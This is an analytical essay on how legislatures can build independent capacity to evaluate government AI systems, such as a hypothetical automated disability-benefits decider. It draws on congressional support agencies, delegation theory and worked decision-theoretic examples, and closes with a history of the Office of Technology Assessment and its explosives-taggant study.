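# Independent evaluation capacity for legislatures overseeing AI

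## Delegation, revocation and the bodies that inform legislatures

Public bodies use artificial intelligence to make or shape decisions about people, and the legislatures that allow this must eventually judge whether it is going well. Independent evaluation capacity is a legislature's ability to make that judgement without taking the word of the company that supplies the system or the ministry that runs it. In practice, this requires someone who can examine an AI system and who reports to elected members.

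Suppose a legislature has allowed an AI system to decide claims for disability benefit. A company built the system and the benefits department runs it. The system reads each application along with the medical letters and income records, then grants or refuses the claim. A caseworker sees the file only if the claimant appeals. The three-year permission is about to lapse. The company reports that decisions now take days instead of months and that few turn out to be wrong. The minister agrees. Several members have met constituents who lost their benefit and could not find out why. The legislature must now vote on whether to renew the permission.

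The case is imaginary, but Australia and Britain already have laws of this kind. A section of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, cited in guidance from the benefits agency Services Australia, allows the head of the department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 permits the use of computers in benefit decisions, as the barristers' magazine Counsel notes, though it warns that automation without human oversight may still be an unlawful delegation of authority. Both laws date from the 1990s, when such programs presumably applied fixed rules.

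People can disagree about whether a department has handed a decision over to software. The British benefits department has maintained that it makes no automated decisions and that its software only replaces rule-based processing steps. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the British law-reform charity JUSTICE, records that answer but adds that automation was in many cases leading to significant errors and that secrecy about the algorithms made it hard to understand why. A parliament would have trouble taking back decisions that its own department denies having handed over.

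### A power on paper and a power in practice

Delegation is a legislature's grant of decisions to another agent, here the AI system or the public body that runs it. In the benefits case, the legislature delegates decisions to the department, which in turn delegates them to software. The provider is the company that develops or supplies the system. Revocation means withdrawing the delegation, which legislators can do by ending the system's use, suspending it or refusing to pay for it. The fallback is whatever would do the work after revocation, such as caseworkers, an older procedure or a rival company's product.

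Legislatures usually have the legal power to revoke a delegation, because they can repeal what they enacted and they vote on funding. But they can lose the practical ability to revoke it without any change in the law. In the benefits case, the caseworkers who once decided claims have retired or moved to other posts, and the department has redesigned its forms around the software. The records that would show how often the system wrongly refuses people are on the company's servers. A member who proposes to stop the system therefore has no figures of their own to compare with the company's, and the minister can accurately reply that stopping it would leave claimants waiting for months.

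A power to revoke is credible if it has not decayed in this way. The legislature could use it on good evidence and with tolerable consequences, so others expect it to do so when warranted.

Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995 but, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), never repealed the statute that set out the office's duties and powers. The office has therefore continued to exist on paper, without the capacity to carry out those duties.

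### Four kinds of work that go by similar names

Before the vote, the committee in charge of benefits asks for independent advice. It could receive any of four products, and the difference matters because three of them can be written without running the system.

A research briefing collects and explains what people already know. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) does this for the US Congress. It analyses current policies and the likely impact of alternatives, and delivers the results as reports, confidential memoranda and consultations. A briefing on benefits would set out what the statute permits, how other countries automate claims and what claimants' groups have complained about. It is quick and often just what a new member needs. But the analyst measures nothing, so if the only published error rate comes from the company, the briefing will contain that figure.

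Technology assessment has a wider scope and looks further ahead. The *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021), from the US Congress's audit body, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines it as a thorough and balanced analysis of how an innovation interacts with society, the environment and the economy, including indirect and delayed effects. An assessment of automated benefit decisions might examine what happens to appeals when nobody can reconstruct the reasons for a refusal, or to a department's expertise after ten years without caseworkers. GAO's audits often contain recommendations, whereas its assessments may include policy options, which are addressed to policymakers in general and do not endorse a particular course. A 2020 GAO assessment of AI tools in patient care included such options. Because the subject is always a technology, a committee could read an excellent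 assessment of automated decision-making and still not know whether the system its own department bought decides claims correctly.

A performance audit examines whether public programmes and institutions meet the principles of economy, efficiency and effectiveness, analyses the causes where they fall short, and recommends improvements. This standard definition comes from *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), published by INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit bodies. A guide from INTOSAI (2025) also lists government "systems" among the things to examine, which presumably allows auditors to examine software.

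The 2019 standards distinguish attestation engagements from direct reporting engagements, which bears directly on AI. In an attestation engagement, the audited party measures its own performance and the auditor gathers evidence on whether to believe the result. In a direct reporting engagement, the auditor does the measuring. Financial audits always work by attestation and performance audits normally work by direct reporting, but a performance audit could use both. Auditors of the benefits system, for example, might time the decisions and add up the costs themselves, yet take the error rate from the company after checking how the company calculated it. Members would then need to read the wording closely, because INTOSAI separates reasonable assurance, in which auditors state positively that the information is sound, from limited assurance, in which they report only that they found nothing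 to suggest otherwise.

Direct evaluation means testing what the system does. An evaluator could give it old claims on which experts have agreed the right answer, or change one detail in a claim, such as the claimant's postcode, and see whether the decision changes. Experienced caseworkers could re-decide a sample of real refusals. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates AI models. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* mentions its comparison of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with leading American models.

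At a 2026 hearing excerpted in the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, a member noted that CRS had tested whether six language models could summarise a bill accurately, and that they had failed. CRS could run that test because its analysts write bill summaries themselves and can recognise a bad one. Few legislative staff could recognise a bad summary of the medical evidence in a disability claim.

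"Evaluation" can refer to different kinds of work. GAO's *Designing Evaluations* (2012) uses "program evaluation" for a systematic study of how well a programme is working and why, which is closely related to performance audit. The Great American AI Act, a draft House bill of June 2026, would have CAISI evaluate AI systems and GAO evaluate the government's progress in adopting them, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. From here on, "evaluation" means testing or measuring what a system does, not reviewing documents about it.

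The benefits committee probably needs more than one of the four. A direct test might show that the system wrongly refuses many people with mental illness without showing how long the department would need to rehire caseworkers. An audit could provide that estimate.

### The bodies that do the work

A legislative support agency is a permanent expert body that works for the legislature rather than the executive. The US Congress has three such agencies and used to have four.

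The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, works only for Congress and serves committees and members of both parties. It began in 1914 as a reference unit. For more than fifty years its staff mainly supplied facts and passed on analysis by other government agencies, private organisations and scholars, until a 1970 law required it to do more analysis of its own (Congressional Research Service, 2008). In fiscal year 2024 it produced 75,000 custom responses and about 1,000 new reports, according to First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*. The same newsletter argues that the agency has grown timid. A 2004 memorandum required "neutrality" of staff who spoke in public, and Kevin Kosar, a former CRS analyst, recalls that analysts were once under orders not to end a report with a section called "conclusion".

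Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 so that it would have a source of budget information other than the president's budget office and other executive agencies. CBO is best known for its cost estimates, which the law requires for nearly every bill that a full committee approves. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) puts the total at about a thousand a year. Its analysts make no policy recommendations, and their estimates are advisory. If a full committee approved a bill to return benefit claims to caseworkers, CBO would estimate the effect on federal spending over the next five or ten years. The estimate would cover a good part of what a legislature needs to know about the fallback, but not whether the software decides claims correctly.

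The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies. According to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, it dates from 1921, and the president appoints its head, the Comptroller General, to a 15-year term with Senate confirmation. Since 2002, GAO has also carried out technology assessments. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) previously did this work, producing about 750 studies and other papers for Congress in a little over two decades before it lost its funding.

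GAO and Britain's National Audit Office are supreme audit institutions, the highest public audit bodies in their countries. INTOSAI expects each country's law to give its institution enough independence and discretion to do the job. The forms vary, and in some countries the institution is a court whose judges have authority over the officials who handle public money.

A parliamentary science service is an office inside a parliament whose staff explain scientific and technical questions to members, typically in short notes and briefings. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology is one, and First Branch Forecast describes it as the best model of openness to the public.

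### Why some legislatures lean on the executive more than others

In a presidential system, voters elect the legislature and the head of government separately, and rival parties often control the two. If the only experts worked for the president, members of Congress would have to check the president's proposals with the president's own staff. According to the advocacy group Demand Progress, Congress has its own support agencies because it wanted information free of executive-branch bias, and it paid for that information because funding shapes whom an organisation responds to. The chapter *Committees and legislatures* credits CBO, GAO and CRS with enabling Congress to challenge presidential proposals and hold the executive accountable.

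A parliamentary government comes from the parliament's majority. Ministers usually sit in the chamber, civil servants play a larger part in developing policy, and members of the governing party can often get an answer by asking a colleague. Kosar, now at the American Enterprise Institute, contrasts this arrangement with that of Congress in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* to explain why Congress has long had a problem with expertise. The parliamentary arrangement costs little and may be good enough for ordinary legislation. It works poorly in the benefits case because the officials who would brief parliament on the system belong to the department that bought it, and the majority would embarrass its own ministers by stopping it.

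CAISI, which tests AI models, is part of the executive branch, so a Congress that relied on its results would be in much the same position as a parliament that relied on a ministry. A legislature that is independent of the executive can still depend on industry. Transformer reports that company-sponsored briefings supply technical knowledge that Congress lacks, and that Meta and Google spent $26 million and $16.5 million respectively on lobbying across all subjects in a single year.

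### Who should do the work

People who want legislatures to have better evidence about AI disagree about where to put the experts. Some want a dedicated office that works only on technology and only for legislators. The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* makes that case, noting that the big AI companies each bring their own preferred rules to Washington. A House bill with sponsors from both parties would revive OTA as a Congressional Office of Technology, and MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* reports that the office would have to answer members' technical requests within 14 days. The bill specifies no funding, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*. That omission matters because OTA still exists in law and lacks only money.

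Others would build on the audit office. OTA's critics were already making this argument in 1995, when they said OTA duplicated work that GAO and others could do. GAO now has a science and technology team of more than 100 people. Kosar calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA.

Legislatures could instead leave the technical work to outside evaluators. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026 that would make developers of the most capable models submit to review by independent verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed by government to check AI developers against stated safety goals. The bill fits the benefits case only loosely. Saxena notes that it would place the lightest duties on companies that only use AI tools built by others, and a contractor that sells claims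 software built on another company's model might well be one of them.

Sceptics doubt that a shortage of expertise is what holds legislatures back. Kosar told Transformer that Congress can shape and fund its support agencies however it likes, and doesn't seem to want to. Members have also reacted badly to unwelcome analysis. According to First Branch Forecast, CRS withdrew a report on tax policy in 2012 after some members disliked its conclusions, then later reissued it with the same conclusions but some weaker language. An evaluator who found fault with the benefits system might expect similar treatment from a majority that had staked its reputation on that system. Kosar still sees value in expertise, and in 2018 he co-wrote a proposal to rebuild OTA.

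## Why a power to revoke may depend on independent evidence

Wherever they would put the experts, all of these proposals assume that a legislature needs evidence from someone other than the provider. The argument for that assumption has three premises:

1. People share equally in controlling a delegate only if they can withdraw the delegation.
2. Withdrawal is a real option only if the people's representatives can tell when to use it.
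3. The representatives cannot learn this from the provider's own reports, because the provider gains when the delegation continues.

If all three premises are true, the representatives need another source of evidence. But each premise has weak points, and the last is too strong as stated.

### Control and the option to withdraw

The link between control and withdrawal comes from political philosophy. Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, asks what could justify a state's power over its citizens. He writes in the republican tradition, which treats freedom as the absence of domination. Someone dominates you if they can interfere in your choices at will, even if they never do. A slave with a kind master is still subject to the master's will. For the same reason, Pettit denies that good results alone can justify a government its citizens do not control. By that standard, it would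 not be enough to show that the benefits software decides most claims correctly.

Pettit briefly considers a state run by a robot that has no will of its own and does everything citizens might wish. He doubts that any robot could keep the law up to date as people's sense of their own interests changed. Even if one could, he argues, citizens would still need a way to raise questions about it and decide whether to keep it. Otherwise later generations would live under the will of the people who installed it. The claimants in the benefits case, then, would presumably have a complaint against the people who brought in the software and made it hard to remove, not against the software.

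He explains control with a smaller example. You keep flying abroad at weekends on impulse and it costs too much, so you give a friend your passport and tell them to return it only at a week's notice. When the friend refuses to hand it over on a Friday night, they are following your instructions and do not dominate you. It presumably matters that you could get the passport back by giving a week's notice.

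Pettit concedes that a state differs from the friend because no citizen created it or can set its terms alone. He looks instead for constraints on the state that everyone can influence equally and is ready to accept. The institutions that might impose them include competitive elections, courts, public protest and independent auditing of the bodies that make decisions. He mentions auditing only briefly, in a long list, and has public bodies in mind. His text gives good support for the idea that citizens must be able to reopen a delegation, but little for the idea that they need auditors to do it.

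Pettit (2013) argues in *Democratic control* that popular influence over government must be individualised, unconditioned and efficacious. Influence is unconditioned, roughly, if it does not depend on the goodwill of those subject to it. A legislature that can inspect the benefits system only while the company agrees to share its records would fail that condition, even if the company had shared them freely so far.

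An argument from equality supports a power to revoke less directly. In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) rejects several common defences of democracy, including that it gives people what they want and that it realises a kind of self-government, and bases his own defence on social equality. Pettit reads him as objecting to some people being inferior to others, not to domination as such, so that powerful individuals would trouble him where a powerful state might not. The worry about the benefits system would then be that a few executives and officials have far more say than anyone else over who gets support. In *Replies*, Kolodny considers remedies for shared social arrangements that leave some people inferior, including giving everyone equal influence over the arrangements and changing them so that they give nobody greater power. Neither remedy is a right to revoke. An argument for that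 right also needs the premise that a delegate's extra power is less objectionable while everyone else can jointly take it back. I think most egalitarians would accept this premise.

Elected representatives are delegates too. *What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy?* (2018) argues that equality gives people reason to prefer elected government to oligarchy or hereditary monarchy, but that it is hard to justify officials' wide discretion between elections on the same ground. Members who vote to keep the software add another layer of discretion to one that is already awkward. Still, some delegation is unavoidable, and Fukuyama, in *Valuing the Deep State Part IV*, considers both delegation and some bureaucratic autonomy necessary in any hierarchical organisation. A legislature that cannot supervise every benefit decision has to rely heavily on its power to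 end the arrangement.

### Knowing when to withdraw

Economists distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Members who can vote to end the benefits system but cannot tell whether it is failing have only formal authority.

Legislators without independent evidence could still vote to revoke on a hunch, as voters sometimes do when they remove a government. But a legislature that revokes more or less at random gives providers no reason to improve their systems, since a sound system is as likely to lose its permission as a failing one.

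Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, uses "scrutability" to mean how easily overseers can understand a government action and find out who was responsible for it, and treats it as a precondition for accountability. Governments hire experts to deal with complicated problems, and courts and legislatures then struggle to follow the experts' work. During the US Supreme Court's deliberations over *Chevron*, a case about emissions rules, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." In Caputo's history, overseers increasingly coped by checking that an agency had followed the right procedure, which is easier than checking whether the agency was right. A complete file on how the department bought its benefits software might pass such a check even if it contained no evidence that the software decides claims correctly.

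Even a fairly simple system can pose this difficulty. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that all oversight presupposes overseers who can independently evaluate what they oversee, and rates six arrangements for governing AI partly on that basis. The simplest concerns COMPAS, a proprietary statistical tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. In Rost's view, anyone with statistical training could assess it if they had access. But the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method because it was a trade secret. The court let judges keep using the tool, with written warnings and on condition that it did not determine the sentence. The ratings are one analyst's judgements, and Rost offers the patterns across the six cases only as hypotheses, but the court's inability to verify the method does not depend on either.

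### What a provider's report is worth

Political scientists have studied this problem as one between a principal, who delegates, and an agent, who acts. In *The Logic of Delegation* (1991), D. Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins distinguish hidden information, which the agent has and the principal lacks, from hidden action, which the principal cannot observe. The company's private error figures would be hidden information, and quietly adjusting the software to refuse more borderline claims would be hidden action. Principals can respond by writing better contracts, choosing agents more carefully or appointing a second agent to check the first. They can also demand reports, which takes little effort, but the agent writes those reports.

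Congress has faced this problem with the president's budget office. The reading notes *Kiewiet and McCubbins the logic of delegation* describe the conventional wisdom as being that Congress abdicated. From 1921 it gave the president sole authority to propose the annual budget, and it later let the budget office clear legislative proposals and officials' testimony before they reached Congress. The notes cite the creation of CBO and GAO as attempts to undo some of this. Kiewiet and McCubbins dispute that delegation amounts to abdication, because a principal with suitable checks can delegate a great deal and still get roughly what it wants.

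Jeffrey Banks (1989) modelled one such check. In his model, an agency knows what its service costs but the legislature does not. The agency requests a budget, and the legislature can grant it, refuse it or pay for an audit to find the true cost. Audits are expensive, so the legislature will not always want one, but the possibility of an audit limits how far the agency can inflate its request.

Banks and Barry Weingast (1992) argued that politicians are less likely to create an agency if they foresee that they will be unable to monitor it, so the agencies that exist tend to be the ones they can monitor. This is a reason for optimism about AI, and even a reason for providers to welcome evaluators, since legislatures might otherwise refuse to delegate. But this argument depends on foresight, and the legislators who passed the Australian and British benefit laws in the 1990s could hardly have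 considered how they would check today's systems.

Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), ask when a listener can learn from a speaker who knows more. Shared interests help, but even where interests conflict, the listener can still learn if something outside the conversation deters lying, such as a penalty or a real chance that someone will check. The premise that representatives cannot learn from a provider's reports is therefore too strong.

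Suppose that renewal is worth £10 million to the company and that it knows its system is failing. If it admits this, it loses the renewal and gets nothing. If it lies, there is a one in five chance that auditors will check the claim. They always discover the truth when they check, and the company then loses the renewal and pays a £50 million penalty. Lying has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50, or minus £2 million, so the company does better to be honest. If auditors check only one claim in ten, the expected value of lying rises to £4 million.

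So a modest amount of independent checking can make a provider's own reports informative. A legislature may not need to test every system it permits, but it does need someone who could test any of them. Penalties also don't help when a provider is unaware of its system's errors. A company that has never looked for errors in claims from people with mental illness can honestly report that it has found none.

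### The benefits vote in numbers

How good the evidence must be depends on what is at stake. Suppose that keeping a failing benefits system for another three years would cost 100 more than revoking it, counting both money and the hardship of people wrongly refused. Revoking a sound system would cost 40 more than keeping it. If *p* is the probability that the system is failing, the expected loss is 100*p* from keeping it and 40(1 − *p*) from revoking it. Members should revoke when the loss from keeping it is larger:

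100*p* > 40(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 40/140, or about 0.286.

Members initially put the probability of failure at 0.15. Keeping the system then has an expected loss of 15, compared with 34 for revoking it, so they keep it. The company reports success, but it would have done so whether the system succeeded or failed, so the probability stays at 0.15.

Suppose an independent evaluator has a test that detects 80% of failing systems and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Among 1,000 systems like this one, 150 would be failing, and the test would flag 120 of them. It would also flag 85 of the 850 sound systems. After a bad result, the probability of failure is 120/205, or 0.585, and members should revoke. After a good result, it is below 0.04, and they should keep the system. Missed failures would still contribute 3 to the expected loss and false alarms 3.4, for a total of 6.4, compared with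 15 without the test. The test is therefore worth up to 8.6 to the legislature before anyone has seen the result.

A poor test can be worth nothing. If it detects only 20% of failures and its false-alarm rate is unchanged, a bad result raises the probability to 0.261. That is below the threshold, so members would keep the system whatever the result. A provider that influences how evaluators test its system could cause this without falsifying anything.

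Even the good test can become useless if it is expensive to stop using the software. Suppose the department has let its caseworkers go and would have to spend 60 on hiring and retraining. Keeping a failing system is now only 40 worse than revoking it, while revoking a sound one is 100 worse than keeping it. The threshold for revoking rises to 100/140, or 0.714. A bad test result puts the probability that the system is failing at 0.585, so members should keep it even though it is more likely than not to be failing. At an exit cost of 100, they would have no reason to revoke even if they were certain it was failing.

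The quality of the replacement has a similar effect. If the caseworkers who took over made enough mistakes to add 50 to the cost of revocation, the threshold would be 0.643 and the good test would again leave the vote unchanged. So an evaluator has to examine the system's performance, the alternative and the cost of exit, because even an excellent test of the software alone may not affect the vote.

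Policy can also change exit costs. If the department paid to keep up the skills of enough caseworkers to serve as a fallback, and this lowered the exit cost from 60 to 40, the threshold would fall to 0.571. A bad test result would then justify revocation again, so the test would regain its value.

The figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain. Confirming that the test detects 80% of failures would require cases where the right answer is already known. Members would also disagree about how to weigh wrongly refusing a claimant against delaying everyone else. An evaluator can inform that judgement but has no special authority to make it.

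### Complaints, courts and the press

A legislature may be able to get its evidence with less effort by waiting for people to complain. McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz made the classic case for this in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), which contrasted two ways of supervising agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress on its own initiative examines a sample of an agency's work for problems. In fire-alarm oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to challenge decisions and seek remedies, and steps in when they complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members sensibly prefer fire alarms, because other people bear much of the burden and members spend their time on problems that somebody cares about. Apparent neglect of oversight may just reflect this preference.

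The risk-assessment tool COMPAS offers some support for this idea. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS falsely flagged Black defendants as high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants, and Rost notes that several jurisdictions restricted or withdrew such tools after criticism. Legislatures did not need their own evaluators to learn of the disparity, because ProPublica acted as an independent evaluator and measured the error rates. Defendants could not have calculated those rates from their own cases. Rost also finds no systematic mechanism for reporting or investigating errors in algorithmic sentencing.

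Benefit claimants would have similar trouble. They know that the department refused them, but they often don't know whether the refusal was wrong or whether other people in their position fared better. Some will give up without appealing, and those who receive money by mistake are unlikely to complain. A sound system will also attract complaints, since people dislike losing benefits even when the decision is right.

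Suppose that complaints surge for 60% of failing systems and 30% of sound ones. Among the same 1,000 systems, that means 90 failing ones and 255 sound ones, so a surge would raise the probability of failure from 0.15 to 0.261. This is the same figure as for the poor test, and it is still too low to justify revocation. But if members respond to the surge by commissioning the good test, a bad result raises the probability to about 0.74, which is enough to justify revocation even with an exit cost of 60. The calculation assumes that complaints and test errors are unrelated once one knows whether the system is failing. The true figure would be lower if both tended to be wrong about the same systems. Still, the result is a reasonable argument for using complaints to decide which systems to test, which is cheaper than testing every system and more reliable than acting on complaints alone.

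### Revoking without giving reasons

Another objection is that a people owes its delegate no explanation when it takes back a power, just as you need no reason to ask a friend to return your passport. *Freedom and political form* criticises Pettit for leaving "the people" out of his theory as an actor that can transform its institutions. Someone who shares that concern might think that requiring evidence lets experts make a political choice. For example, a majority might believe that a person should decide every disability claim, however accurate the software is, and no accuracy test could show that they were wrong.

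The objection is right about what a legislature may do, but the argument for evidence concerns whether it can use its power well. Most proposals to revoke will rest at least partly on checkable allegations of errors or delays. Even a legislative majority that objects to software on principle has to know who will decide claims in the month after it revokes.

Claimants also have an interest in the answer. Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test". If the state is under proper control, people on the losing side of a decision can regard it as bad luck and have no reason to resent it as the imposition of someone else's will. A claimant who waits half a year for money because members scrapped a reliable system on a hunch might find it hard to regard the delay as bad luck.

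Evidence can lead members to keep a system as well as to end it. If bad headlines had persuaded members that the probability of failure was 0.30, they would revoke without a test, at an expected loss of 28. With the good test, they would keep the system after a good result, and the expected loss would fall to 8.8. A provider with a sound product can therefore benefit from the test.

### Who carries the burden of proof

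I think the most serious objection is that requiring evidence may protect the delegate. Once everyone agrees that revocation needs evidence, the minister can answer every critic by asking for more, and the system stays in use while they look for it. The company holds most of the records and has a strong incentive to dispute the method of any study that goes against it.

Caputo describes how such demands accumulate in American administration. A recent revision of the air-quality standard for fine particles changed only one number, but it took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble. An agency trying to withdraw an AI system over the provider's objections could face similar demands.

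Suppose custom or law requires members to show that a system is more likely than not to be failing, which sets the threshold at a probability of 0.5, although the costs justify revocation at 0.286. Whenever the evidence puts the probability between the two, the legislature has to keep a system it would do better to end. If the standard of proof were 0.75, the good test alone could never meet it. The right threshold depends on the costs of wrongly keeping a system and of wrongly ending it, which a courtroom standard of proof does not reflect.

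Delay also makes a test less useful. If losses build up evenly over the three years and the good test takes one year, the expected loss rises from 6.4 to about 9.3. That is still lower than the 15 that members would expect without a test, but a study that took most of the three years would reduce the loss very little.

A legislature can shift the burden by making permission lapse unless the provider earns a renewal, as in the benefits case. Caputo proposes a similar approach for the courts, which would defer to agencies that had audited their AI tools against set standards. Agencies would also keep a dossier on each system's purpose, evaluation and changes. This puts the work on those who want to use the system, but someone outside the agency must still be able to check that the dossier is accurate.

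Members still need evidence even if the permission lapses automatically. If the probability of failure is only 0.15, letting the permission lapse has an expected loss of 34, compared with 15 for renewing it. A provider that understands this may expect members to renew at the last minute, and so have little reason to cooperate. The threat of lapse works better if the legislature arranges the test when it first grants the permission, and settles the evaluator, the records and the date then. Members who doubt the system could then find out how it performs without having to win a vote.

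## How the Office of Technology Assessment worked and why Congress closed it

Congress funded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) from 1974 to 1995. People who want a dedicated technology office to help legislatures with AI usually take OTA as their model, while skeptics tend to point to its closure. OTA's record offers some evidence for both views. In at least two studies, it examined the claims executive agencies made for a technology they wanted to use, which is close to what the benefits committee needs.

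### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the early 1960s members of Congress often had to vote on expensive scientific programmes that they could not assess. George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, said in 1963 that they had to "take a great deal on faith". Senator Edward Bartlett complained the same year that committees too often got their expert advice from the scientists who had proposed a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. Legislatures face the same problem when they rely on a software company's report on its own product.

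Bartlett proposed a congressional science office, and a House subcommittee under Emilio Daddario worked on the idea for the rest of the decade. In the 1972 debate Chuck Mosher, a Republican, as was President Nixon, told the House that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". He said that most proposals for new technology came from those agencies, or at least that the agencies supplied the expert testimony about them. He wanted advisers who answered only to Congress and could help members ask sharper questions and propose better alternatives. The Congressional Research Service quotes these speeches in its history of OTA. It also cites Peter Blair, who wrote a book about the office, as saying that many people saw it as part of Congress's attempt to reassert itself against Nixon.

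Some members objected that GAO or CRS could do the work more cheaply. They lost the vote in 1972, but the same argument was raised again in 1995. The statute Congress passed begins with a finding that the existing agencies were not designed to give Congress timely and "independently developed" information about the effects of technology.

### From a request to a report

A study normally began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, acting alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. OTA's board could also order a study, and so could its director after consulting the board. Ordinary members had no such right, so in the benefits case, the members whose constituents had lost their money would first have had to persuade the committee chair or the board.

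The board consisted of three senators and three representatives from each party, plus the director, who had no vote. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board set OTA's policies, appointed the director to a six-year term and could dismiss the director early. It could also subpoena witnesses and documents if a majority of its thirteen members agreed. That required seven votes and each party had six, so neither could issue a subpoena without support from the other. Executive agencies had to give OTA information on request. The statute does not limit the subpoena power to public bodies, so the board could presumably have used it to get a company's error records.

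An advisory council of ten outside experts, plus the heads of GAO and CRS, reviewed OTA's work when the board asked. The council doesn't seem to have worked very well. Daddario testified in 1977 that Congress had created it in "a hurried effort" to bring in the public and had never properly defined its role.

Outsiders had more influence through the panels that OTA could set up for particular studies. In the two cases below, the panels included academics and people with a direct stake in the result. Panel members criticised the work in progress but did not have to approve the report, for which OTA took sole responsibility. Contractors also did much of the research. Congress capped OTA's own staff at 130 in the late 1970s and at 143 from 1985, and managers relied on outside specialists in fields the staff did not cover.

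Outside reviewers then read the draft, and the finished report went to the committee and usually to the public. OTA set out options for Congress and the likely consequences of each, but did not recommend one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has defended this practice by comparing OTA with the National Academies, a private body of eminent scientists that also advises the government. The Academies generally assemble experts to agree on what Congress should do. Peha thinks members of Congress would often rather see the arguments for and against each choice than be told what to do.

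OTA's annual budget started at $2 million and peaked at $21.3 million in fiscal year 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 prices, although the 1992 budget was slightly larger after adjusting for inflation. The usual count of about 750 OTA publications includes background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

### The ban on laboratories

Under its statute, OTA "shall not, itself, operate any laboratories, pilot plants, or test facilities," a restriction that matters a good deal for AI. The ban and the rest of the statute remained law after the office closed. The ban appears in Justia's *2008 U.S. Code* (2008) and in a more recent copy, PolicyRisk's *Title 2, The Congress*.

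The word "itself" matters because the same section allows OTA to contract with government agencies, companies and universities, and to borrow staff from the executive branch. OTA could therefore pay someone else to run a test. The explosives study below suggests that it could also design and supervise the test.

The ban's meaning for software is much less clear. In 1972 a test facility presumably meant a building full of equipment. An analyst who runs old benefit claims through a model on a rented computer might be operating a test facility or just doing research at a desk. I think the second reading is more natural, but a cautious director could send all such work to contractors. OTA would then depend on outsiders for the part of the job that most needs independence, and its own staff would get little practice. Restoring OTA by funding it under the old statute would leave this question open,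 but Congress could settle it by amending one sentence.

### Explosives that carry a label

In the late 1970s, senators considered a bill to make manufacturers put "taggants" in commercial explosives and gunpowder. There were two kinds. Identification taggants were microscopic plastic chips with coloured layers that formed a code. Police would collect them from the debris after a bombing, read the code and get a list of the last legal buyers of that batch. Detection taggants were tiny capsules that gave off a distinctive vapour, which sensors at airports and public buildings would pick up before the bomb went off.

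The Treasury's Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) was sponsoring taggant technology, and the police generally liked it. The explosives makers said that taggants would be dangerous, expensive and of little use. Both sides knew far more about explosives than the senators did, and both had an interest in the outcome. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs asked OTA to study the taggants' safety, cost and usefulness.

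A law school dean chaired the panel for the Office of Technology Assessment's *Taggants in Explosives* (1980). The other members included executives from explosives companies, an FBI agent, a New York police officer, a representative of airline pilots and a senior official of the National Rifle Association. OTA had little time and mostly reviewed existing research and interviewed people who made, used or investigated explosives. It also sent a questionnaire to about 950 members of a police chiefs' association. Only about 15 percent replied, and OTA admitted that the material sent with it had wrongly implied that a taggant could identify the buyer rather than produce a list of possible buyers.

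Earlier trials, some run by ATF and the FBI and others by the manufacturers' institute, had produced conflicting results on whether investigators could find the taggant chips after an explosion. So OTA planned and supervised a small series of its own, blowing up cars and having people search the wreckage for taggants. It concluded that a trained team could probably collect debris containing taggants in most conditions, but would usually need a laboratory to separate them and read the codes. ATF still maintained that its investigators could do this at the scene.

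OTA found no sign that the chips made dynamite or black powder less safe, though it wanted more tests. But the chips reacted with one brand of smokeless gunpowder and one type of booster charge at high temperatures and concentrations. OTA said manufacturers should treat those combinations as unsafe until someone solved the problem. Almost nobody had tested the detection taggants.

The two sides' cost estimates also differed widely, and OTA found that much of the gap came from how they read the bill. Most of the explosive used in the United States is a cheap mixture of fertiliser and fuel oil. The industry had assumed that the law would cover this mixture, while ATF had assumed that it would not. OTA priced three versions of the programme, at $30 million, $45 million and $268 million a year. The most expensive one included the fertiliser mixture, more precise batch codes and more sensors.

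OTA could not work out how many bombings taggants would solve or prevent, and it called the attempt "an impossible task". Taggants had figured in only one court case, and their effect depended largely on whether bombers would switch to untagged materials. Explosives experts thought they would, because it was technically possible, while police and specialists in terrorism thought most bombers wouldn't bother. OTA said it leaned towards the police view, but it set out the disagreement in a separate section on findings that one side or the other still disputed.

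The report ended with three options for Congress: require taggants and set up a procedure for deciding when they were ready, wait for more research, or drop the idea and look for other ways to catch bombers. OTA said the order of the options had no significance. But it warned that ATF's role in developing taggants might make the Treasury the wrong body to decide whether they were ready.

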